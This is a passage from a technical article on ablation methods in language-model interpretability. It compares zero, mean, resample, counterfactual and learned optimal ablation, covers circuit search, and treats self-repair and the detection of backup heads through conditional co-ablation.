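Peak ablation did the least damage here, but only by a few points. Most of these neurons have a single peak near zero, so the three constants are usually similar. But in RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, accuracy was lower with peak ablation than with mean or zero ablation once 90% of the neurons were ablated. In an image model, the differences between the three were insignificant.

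Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement values for resampling from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, whereas ordinary resample ablation takes them from other prompts in the task. The very poor resampling results in their table are therefore little evidence about how well ordinary resample ablation works.

### Is mean ablation a cheap substitute for resampling?

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on a different input from the same dataset. In the example, the replacement is 3 or 7 with equal chance. Half of the draws match the normal value and cause no error, and the other half change the result by 2, so the average squared error is 2.

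Mean ablation gave the same figure, but it was always right on one kind of prompt and always wrong on the other, whereas resampling is right half the time on each kind.

Resampling also adds variation. On any one prompt, the squared error is 0 or 4, depending on the draw. With ten prompts and one draw for each, the draws alone give the average error a standard deviation of 2/√10, or about 0.63. One run of the experiment might easily give 1.2 and the next 2.8 with the same ten prompts. With a hundred prompts, the standard deviation falls to 0.2. *The Hydra Effect* therefore treats averaging over several samples as necessary for meaningful results.

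Resampling takes more computation as the number of draws per prompt increases. Zero ablation of each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small on 500 prompts takes 72,000 ablated runs. Mean ablation needs a few hundred more runs to compute the averages. Resampling with one draw per prompt needs no extra runs if the replacement values come from the normal runs of the other test prompts, but five draws per prompt raise the total to 360,000.

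The two methods also estimate different quantities. If f(a) is the model's result when the component outputs a, mean ablation computes f(E[a]), the result for the average activation, while resampling estimates E[f(a)], the average result over many activations. In the example, f(E[a]) = |5 − 4| = 1, but E[f(a)] = (1 + 3)/2 = 2. The two would be equal if the later layers were linear, but they aren't linear in a transformer.

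This difference led to a dispute under the forum post by Miller and colleagues, where a commenter asked whether anyone would want mean ablation except as an approximation to resampling that takes less compute. Miller replied that resampling takes no more compute, since both methods just insert a different value, and that resampling biases the model towards some particular wrong output. The commenter then explained that they had meant running the model with every possible replacement and averaging the results, which takes more compute. On that view, mean ablation and a single random draw are both ways to approximate that average with less compute.

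If the target is the average result over natural replacements, single draws seem to be the better approximation. They are noisy but unbiased, so with enough draws the average result in the example approaches 2, whereas mean ablation would give 1 however many prompts the researcher used. But a researcher may instead want to know how the model performs without a component's information. In that case, it may be better to use a suitable constant, which can avoid inserting information about another prompt.

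Miller's example was a test of a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that identifies which of three sports an athlete plays. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed this ability with both methods. A model that has lost it scores 33% under mean ablation, the same as guessing, but 0% under resampling. Miller and colleagues attribute the 0% to resampling pushing the model towards a different sport. But independent draws from three equally common sports would match the right one a third of the time, so this explanation requires replacements that nearly always come from another sport. That would be closer to counterfactual ablation than to resampling as the table defines it.

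The measured error also depends on when the averaging happens. In the example, averaging the model's results over many draws first gives a result of 2 on every prompt. That is 1 away from either normal result, so the squared error is 1. Computing the squared error for each draw and then averaging gives an error of 2. A paper that uses several draws per prompt should state which method it used.

Zero and mean ablation carry a further risk when a researcher ablates many components at once. A commenter on the forum post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that the researcher can then get almost any result by selecting important components whose effects cancel out, and recommends ablating stochastically instead.

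### Matched inputs and Gaussian noise

Counterfactual ablation tests whether a component carries one particular detail. In the example, a matched prompt that swaps the position of the repeated name changes every 3 to a 7 and every 7 to a 3. Each result is then wrong by 2, which gives an error of 4. A matched prompt that changed the names but kept their positions would leave the value of a unchanged, which gives an error of 0. Both errors are correct, because the component carries the position and not the names.

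Counterfactual ablation gives an error of 4, twice that of mean or resample ablation, because every prompt receives the misleading value. This makes the method sensitive, but its effect doesn't measure how much worse the model would perform if it were just missing the information.

Li and Janson think counterfactual ablation may be the best of the older methods for isolating the effect of lost information, when a researcher can construct it well. The two inputs share most of their tokens, so the replacement is less likely to conflict with the rest of the model's activations. But researchers have to design the pairs for each task, and the tokens usually have to line up. Suitable pairs may not exist for more general behaviours. The replacement also depends on x, so it may preserve information that helps with the task.

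Another way to avoid conflicts is to draw the replacement from the values that are plausible given everything else, an idea from feature-attribution methods, which measure how much each part of an input matters. This works poorly inside a network because, as Li and Janson point out, the other neurons in a layer nearly determine any one neuron's value. The only plausible replacement would often be close to the original value, so inserting it would ablate almost nothing.

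Adding Gaussian noise tests how well the model tolerates a blurred value, and the result depends on the amount of noise. In the example, the component's standard deviation is 2, and noise of that size gives an error of about 2.9. Noise three times as large gives an error of about 25, five times the error from zero ablation.

In older work, researchers often added noise to the input instead of to a component. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with replacing words. They ran a model on a normal prompt and saved its activations. Then they ran it on a corrupted version, restored one component's saved activation and measured how much of the original behaviour returned. To corrupt the prompt, they either replaced the key tokens with similar ones ("The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum") or added noise to those tokens' initial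 vectors. The noise had three times the vectors' usual standard deviation.

Corrupting the prompt with noise and replacing its words often gave different results. One experiment on GPT-2 XL used 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time, at the last token of the subject. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was much weaker with replaced words. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words.

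For IOI, they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name in 500 prompts and looked for heads whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by probability, word replacement detected three of the four S-Inhibition Heads and one of the three main Name Movers, while noise detected two S-Inhibition Heads and no main Name Movers. Noise also made one Duplicate Token Head look harmful, although earlier work had found that it helps with the task.

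The attention patterns help explain this. On normal prompts, the Name Movers gave the correct name an average attention of 0.58. Replacing the repeated name swapped the roles of the two names, and the heads attended to the new correct name as usual. Under noise, they split their attention between the names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs recovered the full logit difference after word replacement, but only 49% of it after noise. The noise had apparently damaged other parts of the mechanism as well as removing the name.

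Zhang and Nanda called this evidence tentative and didn't claim that results from noise are generally inflated. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, word replacement gave sharper peaks than noise. They recommended word replacement whenever possible, and noise when no similar words align with the original tokens.

In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda also preferred matched prompts, and described the mean as only "slightly more principled" than zero. They stressed that the direction of the patch matters. Inserting corrupted activations into a normal run tests which components are necessary for the behaviour, while inserting normal activations into a corrupted run tests which are sufficient to restore it. Zhang and Nanda tested only the second direction, so their comparison doesn't show which values are best for ablating a component in an otherwise normal run.

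### How much the choice changes real results

Mean ablation and resampling can be nearly interchangeable for ranking components. Li and Janson used different ablation methods to rank the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small by their effects on IOI, then compared each ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation. The correlation was 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resampling and 0.833 for an average over the counterfactual prompts, but 0.590 for zero ablation. These figures measure agreement with another imperfect method, not accuracy, but they suggest that zero ablation ranked the components differently from the other methods.

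The choice of replacement can reverse a conclusion about a single component. A forum study from May 2026 examined induction in Gemma-2-2B, in which the model predicts B after A because A B appeared earlier in the text. Its author trained an SAE on the residual stream after layer 12 and found a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a token. They then ablated the heads of that layer one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences and measured how the feature's strength changed.

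| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | About 0% | +14% |
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |

In the zero-ablation column, head 3 appears to drive the feature. The author had half drafted a write-up of this as a clean circuit before trying mean ablation, which didn't reduce the feature for any head. But zero ablation wasn't always misleading. Ablating head 6 reduced a different feature, one for repeated phrasing, by about 30% with both methods.

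The author concluded that the apparent circuit was an artefact of forcing the head to an unnatural value. That is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that head 3 supplies a fairly constant amount that the feature needs to activate. Zero-ablation would remove this amount and mean-ablation would keep it, so both measurements could be right. The mean may also have preserved part of the signal under study, because it came from the same artificial sequences, all of which contain a repeated token. Resampling, which the author didn't try, and a mean over ordinary text would both help to separate these possibilities.

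The study covers one layer of one model. Its author retrained the SAE with two other random seeds and reports that the qualitative finding held in all three SAEs, but the effect sizes in the table come from a single run. In a related test, ablating the 50 features most associated with induction lowered the model's accuracy by 10.1, 18.8 and 12.2 percentage points in the three SAEs. Ablating 50 random features in the original SAE lowered it by less than 1 point. Feature numbers changed with the seed, but each SAE had a feature for second occurrences among its top five.

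Broader claims can be much less sensitive to the replacement value. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use different neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each of 46 tasks, they ablated the 0.1% of MLP neurons that seemed most important and tested the model on the other tasks. They used counterfactual values in their main experiments, then repeated the test on Qwen2.5-32B with mean and zero ablation. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, first on other tasks from the same domain and then on tasks from other domains.

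| Domain of the ablated neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

With all three methods, the neurons mattered more for their own domain than for the others, but the effect sizes differed. In physical reasoning, the counterfactual effect was eight times the mean-ablation effect. Zero ablation did more damage than mean ablation in two domains and less in the other two, so neither is reliably less damaging.

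Han and colleagues expected counterfactual values to have the largest effect because they push the model towards a wrong answer instead of just removing information. They selected neurons by estimated response to counterfactual replacement, which may have widened the gap.

The Gemma and Qwen results are compatible. Han and colleagues compared averages over many pairs of tasks, ablating more than a thousand neurons each time, and looked only at which of two effects was larger. The Gemma study tested whether one head drives one feature, and a constant offset or an unnatural value in that head could account for the entire effect.

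## Can the replacement value be learned?

Zero and the mean are guesses at a neutral value. Li and Janson proposed in 2024 that researchers could also find one by training. They wanted to know how well a model could have done a task without a given component, so they looked for the replacement that harms performance least among those that carry no information about the current prompt.

Any total ablation meets the first condition, since its replacement, fixed or random, is statistically independent of the input x. Optimal ablation adds the second condition by using the constant a*, the value of c that minimises

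g(c) = E[L(M(x, c), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the full model's output, M(x, c) is its output when the component's value is replaced with c, and L measures the difference between the two, usually as KL divergence. E is the average over the task's prompts.

The loss compares the ablated model's output with the full model's output instead of with the right answers. A full set of probabilities contains much more information than one correct token, so the estimate needs fewer prompts. This comparison also prevents a circuit from scoring better than the model it is meant to explain, which could otherwise happen because a model may be less accurate on a narrow task so that it does better on other text.

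### Why no total ablation does less damage

The proof takes four steps.

1. Every constant c has an average loss g(c), and a* is the constant with the lowest.
2. Suppose the replacement is random, as in resampling, and look only at the runs where it happened to equal c. Because it is independent of the prompt, these runs have the usual mix of prompts, so their average loss is g(c).
3. The loss over all runs is therefore an average of g(c) over the values that the replacement takes.
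4. An average can't be lower than the smallest value that g takes, which is g(a*).

Step 2 fails for counterfactual ablation, where the replacement depends on the prompt. A counterfactual value can therefore do less damage than any constant.

In the earlier numerical example, the component outputs 3 or 7 equally often and the later layers compute |a − 4|, so the normal results are 1 and 3. Replacing the output with a constant gives the same result r on every prompt, with an error of ((r − 1)² + (r − 3)²)/2. The smallest possible error is 1, at r = 2, so a* is 6 or 2. Zero ablation gave an error of 5, so spoofing accounted for 4 of it. Mean and resample ablation each gave an error of 2, half of it from spoofing.

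The component never outputs 6, but replacing its output with either of its natural values, 3 or 7, does twice as much damage as replacing it with 6. Optimal ablation chooses a value based only on how well the later layers handle it, so the value can be off-distribution.

There may be no constant that makes the later layers give a hedged answer. For example, if they could output only 1 or 3, every constant would give an error of at least 2, while a hedged answer of 2 would give an error of 1. Li and Janson acknowledge this limitation for components that normally convey strong and exact information.

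### Training the constant

There is no general formula for a*, so Li and Janson start at the mean and use stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the constant to lower the loss on a small batch of prompts. In the example, the error falls as c rises from 5, so training moves c up to 6. Starting from zero would lead to 2 instead. In a real network, training can also stop at a value that is better only than nearby values, so the result approximates a*.

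The mean is already optimal if the loss is squared error and the later layers are linear in the component's output, with coefficients that don't depend on that output. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on removing units to shrink a network, gives a formula for a less restrictive case by approximating the loss around each normal activation with a quadratic curve. The best constant is then a mean that gives more weight to inputs where the loss curves more steeply, plus a correction for the loss's slope. The formula requires no training, but it can miss a bend in the loss further from the normal activation. In the example, it returns 5, the ordinary mean, because the approximation doesn't capture the turn in |a − 4| at 4.

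When Li and Janson ablated single components, they trained a separate constant for each token position. With prompts of different lengths, a constant used only at position 20 would reveal that the prompt has at least 20 tokens, so they used one shared constant for all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards. For circuits, they used a single constant per component, shared across all positions. This also makes the method usable on ordinary text, where matched prompts with aligned tokens are hard to construct.

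The main drawback is compute. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, needed 10,725 training steps of 16 prompts each for one IOI circuit, or about 170,000 forward and backward runs. Mean ablation needs a few hundred forward runs. Ranking all 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small requires a separate constant for each. Mueller and colleagues report that the runtime of optimal ablation becomes intractable as models grow. They used it on GPT-2 small and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but not on their 2- and 8-billion-parameter models. Later studies often use methods that need less compute. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists optimal ablation among the alternatives to zero ablation but uses mean ablation for its robustness check.

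Training can also overfit. Learning one constant for every head and MLP block in GPT-2 small means training about 18,000 numbers, which could fit the peculiarities of a small set of prompts. Zhang and colleagues trained on 13,000 IOI prompts, stopped once the loss on separate validation prompts had not improved for three passes through the data, and reported results on a third set.

### Single components

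Li and Janson compared optimal ablation with five other methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. The third column shows, for the median component, the damage from optimal ablation as a percentage of the damage from that row's method.

| Ablation | Average damage (KL divergence) | Optimal damage as a share | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
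| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Optimal ablation agreed best with counterfactual ablation, the older method that Li and Janson prefer. The median damage was similar under both methods, but the average was more than eight times as high under counterfactual ablation, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference. Li and Janson would attribute the difference to spoofing by the counterfactual values, but the table can't rule out that the trained constant also supplies something useful.

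They also tried trained constants in causal tracing, the kind of restoration experiment that Zhang and Nanda ran on factual prompts. In GPT-2 XL, when a trained constant hid the subject, restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the right answer's lost probability. When Gaussian noise hid it, the highest recovery for any five neighbouring attention layers was 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15–23, recovery averaged 1.7% with the trained constant and 7.0% with noise.

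The constant therefore showed more clearly where the information enters. Li and Janson trained it to maximize recovery, which may have raised the peak. But they trained it the same way for the middle layers, where recovery was lower than with noise, and they measured both on held-out prompts.

### Searching for circuits

A circuit search looks for a small set of edges that preserves the model's behaviour. Li and Janson divided GPT-2 small into 32,491 edges and minimised the KL divergence plus a penalty for every edge kept.

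Trained constants don't fit easily into older search methods. ACDC goes through the edges one by one and removes each edge whose loss costs less than a set threshold. Edge attribution patching ranks edges by a gradient-based estimate of their effect. The best constants depend on which other edges are missing, so either method would have to retrain them for every candidate circuit. Li and Janson therefore designed uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which trains the circuit and the constants together:

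1. Give each edge a probability θ of belonging to the circuit.
2. In each training run, draw a number α for each edge, which then carries α times its normal value plus (1 − α) times the constant. With probability θ(1 − θ), α is a random number between 0 and 1. Otherwise it is exactly 1 (keep the edge) or 0 (ablate it). At θ = 0.5, this means partial ablation in 25% of runs and each of the other two outcomes in 37.5%.
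3. For each partly ablated edge, calculate how quickly the loss changes with α. Averaged over α from 0 to 1, this slope equals the difference in loss between keeping the edge and ablating it.
4. Raise θ if keeping the edge lowers the loss by more than the penalty, and lower θ otherwise.
5. Update the constants using only fully ablated edges, since a value that works well in a mixture may not work alone.
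6. After training, keep every edge with θ above 0.5.

Step 3 is exact when only one edge is partly ablated. UGS partly ablates many edges at once, which requires far fewer runs but lets the edges interfere with each other. Li and Janson assume that the resulting bias is small. A UGS search takes one to two hours on an A100 GPU, about as long as ACDC.

UGS also works with ordinary replacement values. With counterfactual ablation, it found an IOI circuit of 385 edges with a KL divergence of 0.220. The smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable loss had about twice as many edges.

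Small circuits reproduced the model much more closely with trained constants. At 1,000 edges, the loss was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling.

Optimal ablation also made circuits researchers had worked out by hand look better. Besides IOI, Li and Janson studied a task called Greater-Than, where the model completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had 29% less loss than the manual circuit on IOI and 42% less on Greater-Than. Under the other methods, circuits smaller than the manual ones had 84–85% less loss on IOI and 70–84% less on Greater-Than. Li and Janson concluded that spoofing had made the manual circuits look worse than they were. The trained constants may instead have made up for parts missing from those circuits.

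Mueller and colleagues found less benefit in *MIB*, where they trained the constants before using them in edge attribution patching. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the average distance from perfect faithfulness across circuit sizes was 0.30 with trained constants, 0.29 with means and 0.03 with counterfactual values. But they tested every circuit with counterfactual ablation, which favours circuits found with counterfactual values. In a small model built around a known circuit, the AUROC for identifying its edges was 0.77 with trained constants, 0.78 with means and 0.73 with counterfactual values. So there is little evidence that constants trained separately from the circuit help the search.

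### Does the least damage measure importance?

A constant gives the later layers no information about which prompt the model is processing, but like a task average, it can supply whatever all the prompts share. It can also encode which answers are common. If the component in the numerical example output 3 on 90% of prompts instead of half, the best constant would give a result of 1.2, and the error would fall from 1 to 0.36. The component would look much less important even though its function hadn't changed.

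Li and Janson tested whether trained constants could make arbitrary parts of the model perform a task. They compared random IOI circuits of 400–500 edges with circuits found by UGS. The random circuits had an average loss of 4.529 under mean ablation and 2.723 under optimal ablation, so the trained constants lowered the loss by about 40% even in circuits with no particular connection to the task. But the UGS circuits had a loss of only 0.176 under optimal ablation, so the method still clearly distinguished them from random circuits.

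This makes it unlikely that the constants perform the task by themselves. The test is fairly easy to pass, though, because a few hundred random edges will rarely form the paths that IOI needs. UGS selects the edges and the constants together, so a harder test would run the whole search on a network with random weights and measure how low the loss gets.

Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many spare mechanisms would be wasteful. IOI weakens this argument, because Wang and colleagues found Backup Name Mover Heads there, which copy the name when the main Name Movers are ablated. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a more general problem, circuit non-uniqueness, in which two different circuits both perform nearly as well as the full model. A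 low loss then shows that a circuit can do the task, but not that the model normally uses it.

A replacement can also improve a circuit's score for reasons unrelated to the circuit. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), keeping only the circuit preserved 33% of predictions when zeros replaced everything else, but 3% when resampled activations did. Zeroing also removed components that pushed against the predicted answer, so the circuit's score could exceed the full model's. Optimal ablation is partly protected against this because a KL loss penalises too much confidence as well as too little. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) similarly reports that good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were less satisfying.

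Training many constants together can also make their individual values arbitrary. Suppose the later layers use only the sum of two components' outputs, and the best total is 6. The constants 6 and 0 then work as well as 1 and 5, or 100 and −94, so a researcher can't reuse one of them in another circuit. Joint ablation can hide components that cancel each other out. If one always adds some amount and the other subtracts the same amount, replacing both with zero does no damage, although replacing only one might do a lot.

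Some researchers use a much stricter standard. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits a model's weights into small pieces and counts a piece as unimportant on a given input only if ablating it by any amount leaves the output unchanged. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) goes further and uses gradient ascent to find the combination of partial ablations that does the most damage, a search that would expose the cancelling pair.

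The two standards can give opposite results for the same component. In the earlier example, a component outputs 7 on every prompt and the normal result is 3. Optimal ablation replaces 7 with 7, so the result doesn't change, but shrinking the output to 4 changes the result to 0, an error of 9. Optimal ablation measures whether the component's variation across prompts matters, while the stricter test measures whether weakening the component at all harms the result. Optimal ablation seems more relevant for locating the information that a task depends on.

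### What the average can hide

A constant that does little damage on average may still disturb some prompts severely. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) expresses the disturbance to a pair of contrasting prompts as a dose, 2(m − v)/Δ, where v is the replacement, m is the midpoint between the component's two normal values and Δ is the difference between them. A dose of 1 or −1 reproduces one of the two normal values. With a replacement of 6, a pair with values of 3 and 7 gets a dose of −0.5, while a pair with values of 4.9 and 5.1 gets −10. A replacement of 5 would be neutral for both pairs, but no single replacement is neutral for pairs with different midpoints.

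Zhang and colleagues found a related problem in whole circuits. They measured how often a circuit gave the same answer as the full model, separately for prompts the model got right and wrong. Besides IOI, they used a task in which a small four-layer model predicts the next argument name in Python documentation. Each cell in the table shows agreement on the model's correct answers, then on its errors.

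| Ablation | IOI, manual circuit | Python, manual circuit | Python, automatically found circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.5% / 15.2% | 77.1% / 35.8% | 65.6% / 69.4% |
| Resample | 91.2% / 40.6% | 47.2% / 38.9% | 66.3% / 66.3% |
| Optimal | 100% / 10.0% | 81.6% / 42.5% | 89.9% / 60.0% |

On IOI, optimal ablation gave nearly perfect agreement on correct answers but the worst agreement on errors. GPT-2 small makes only 135 errors on the 13,000 training prompts, so they hardly affect the average loss that the constants are chosen to minimise. On the Python task, where the model is wrong about a third of the time, optimal ablation improved the manual circuit's agreement on both correct answers and errors.

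The higher figure for resampling on IOI is weaker evidence than it looks. The task has only two possible answers, so a circuit that makes more mistakes will match some of the model's errors by chance. Resampling also lowered agreement on correct answers.

In a follow-up experiment using mean ablation, Zhang and colleagues restored 63 selected combinations of head and token position that had been missing. Agreement on the model's errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on its correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The restored heads had little effect on average performance but accounted for most of the model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting agreement separately for the prompts that the model gets right and wrong.

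## What if other components take over the removed one's work?

Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small at once. The logit difference, which measures the model's preference for the right name in IOI, fell by only 5%, though the ablation should have removed most of it. When they searched the ablated model again, they found that other heads had taken over the copying, and they selected the eight strongest as the Backup Name Mover Heads. In the intact model, four of these looked much like ordinary Name Movers, two copied both names equally, and two mainly copied the wrong one.

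Self-repair happens when other components change their output after an ablation and make up for the loss. It makes the removed component look less important than it is, which is the opposite of spoofing's usual effect. A better replacement value doesn't solve the problem, because even an ideal constant removes the copied name, and the backup heads can still respond to its absence.

### Direct and total effects

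A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to a logit when every other component keeps its normal output. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which also includes how later components respond. Suppose a head directly adds 3 to the right answer's logit. The table shows two hypothetical ways ablating the head could lower that logit by only 1.

| Contribution to the right answer's logit | Backup: normal run | Backup: head ablated | Suppressor: normal run | Suppressor: head ablated |
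|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| One later component | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Everything else | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Ablation alone can't distinguish a backup from a suppressor. A backup is a later component that starts doing the head's work when the head is removed, so the total effect of 1 understates what the head normally does. A suppressor is a later component that normally cancels part of the head's output and stops when there is nothing left to cancel. In that case, the head's net contribution to the normal run is 1, so the total effect seems a fair measure of it.

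Both mechanisms operate in IOI. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that the three Name Movers directly add 2.52 to the logit difference, but zeroing them all lowers it by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. The contribution of the eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rises from −0.77 to 0.39, so the other heads make up slightly more of the loss than the backups do.

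Some of this self-repair comes from heads that normally make the right answer less likely. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them on ordinary text. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends back to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", it lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. In IOI, the Name Movers predict Mary, and two such heads lower her score. Ablating the Name Movers leaves these two heads little to suppress, so they lower Mary's score less. The paper attributed 39% of the self-repair by later heads to these two.

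### The early evidence

In 2023, *The Hydra Effect* reported self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, the researchers replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its values on 15 other prompts. They compared every layer's direct effect on the model's top answer before and after the replacement. Ablating a layer usually did less damage than the layer's direct effect. The researchers had expected at least as much, since an ablation might also break later layers.

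When a layer was ablated, a later attention layer often increased its contribution, and late MLP layers that normally lowered the top answer's score lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. The ablated layer's direct effect predicted the response best at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variance. Self-repair doesn't require dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected was the cause, because DeepMind had trained this model without it.

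Rushing and Nanda (2024) moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, using a million tokens for most of their models. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. In the table above, that is −1 − (−3) = 2. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the direct effect lost, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect barely correlated with the effect of ablation.

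Part of the repair involved no later head or MLP. Before the model computes its logits, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything that remains gets larger. If no other component responds, the change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

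Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 1, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 1 = −0.72, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than a quarter of the 1-point drop that would otherwise occur.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that, on the tokens where a head's direct effect is largest, rescaling offsets around 30% of that effect on average. They call this figure a rough indication, and they also describe it as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. For one head in a small model, the ratio S/S′ exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor at its normal value, which removes this part of the repair but leaves the rest.

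They also argued that self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than for measuring effects. A few components usually matter far more than the others, so they still stand out even when repair hides part of their effect. This argument is reasonable for ordinary text, where repair is incomplete, but less convincing for IOI, where the total effect of the Name Movers is only about a ninth of their direct effect.

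### How to find a dormant backup

Tests that ablate one component at a time can't detect a backup that does nothing until the main component fails. Gong and colleagues prove this with an example in which the output is q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 if the main component is present and 0 if it isn't, and b is the same for the backup. Removing only the backup leaves the output at 1, as does removing an unrelated component, which doesn't appear in the formula.

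| Ablated | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Backup | 1 |
| Unrelated component | 1 |
| Primary | 1 |
| Primary and backup | 0 |
| Primary and unrelated component | 1 |

Ablating the primary, the backup, or the unrelated component alone has no effect. The gradient with respect to b doesn't reveal the backup either, because it equals 1 − q, which is zero while the primary is present. Only the joint ablations distinguish the backup from the unrelated component.

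Conditional co-ablation applies this idea to a real model:

1. Choose a primary set, such as the three Name Movers.
2. Run the intact model and record its logits.
3. Ablate each remaining component alone and measure how far the logits move.
4. Ablate the whole primary set and record the logits as a new baseline.
5. Keep the primary set ablated, ablate each remaining component as well, and measure how far the logits move from the new baseline.
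6. Subtract the result of step 3 from that of step 5, and rank the components by this growth.

The size of a movement is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. This measure ignores any equal shift in all the logits, because that doesn't change the probabilities. It also doesn't require the researcher to specify the right answer.

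Gong and colleagues tested on IOI whether the ranking placed the eight known backup heads above the other 133 candidates. The table gives the AUROC for each of four replacement values. "Gaussian" means replacing the activation with a random draw from a Gaussian with the component's usual mean and spread, not adding noise to it.

| Ranking | Zero | Mean | Resample | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
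| Effect of ablating each head alone | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

The improvement is large for every replacement value, and much of it comes from the subtraction. With zero ablation, ranking by step 5 alone scored 0.758 because heads that were already important stayed near the top. Even with the subtraction, only four of the top eight heads under zero ablation were known backups, despite the high AUROC. Some of the other four may be backups that Wang and colleagues missed, since preventing the top eight from responding to the loss of the Name Movers lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the known backups.

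Gong and colleagues drew one value per head for each of the two random replacements and used it in both step 3 and step 5. Suppose an unrelated head has an effect of 0.2 with one draw and 0.5 with another, whether or not the Name Movers are present. If each step used a new draw, the head's effect could appear to grow by 0.3. With the same draw in both steps, the growth is zero. The result still depends on the value drawn, so a careful researcher would repeat the whole comparison with several draws.

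General disruption doesn't explain the result. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the Name Movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. With these as the primary set, the average AUROC was only about 0.40. Rescaling doesn't explain the result either, because holding the normalisation fixed raised the score under zero ablation from 0.941 to 0.983.

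### What the method costs and misses

Conditional co-ablation takes about twice as many runs as ablating each head alone. With 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, it needs 283 ablated runs per prompt instead of 141. Scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes rather than three on one GPU with 48 prompts.

Testing every candidate with each Name Mover separately would take 567 runs and still miss interactions among larger groups. If either of two primaries or a backup is enough to produce the answer, ablating the backup with one primary leaves the other primary to produce it. Conditional co-ablation avoids this by removing all the primaries together. In IOI the pairwise version scored 0.927, so the larger groups added little there. But conditional co-ablation tests backups one at a time, so two interchangeable backups could each compensate for the other's removal and both look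 irrelevant.

The researcher also has to know the primary set in advance. A partial set can be enough, since one Name Mover gave an AUROC of 0.94. Including unrelated heads does more harm than leaving out primary ones. Adding four unrelated heads to the three Name Movers lowered the AUROC to 0.74.

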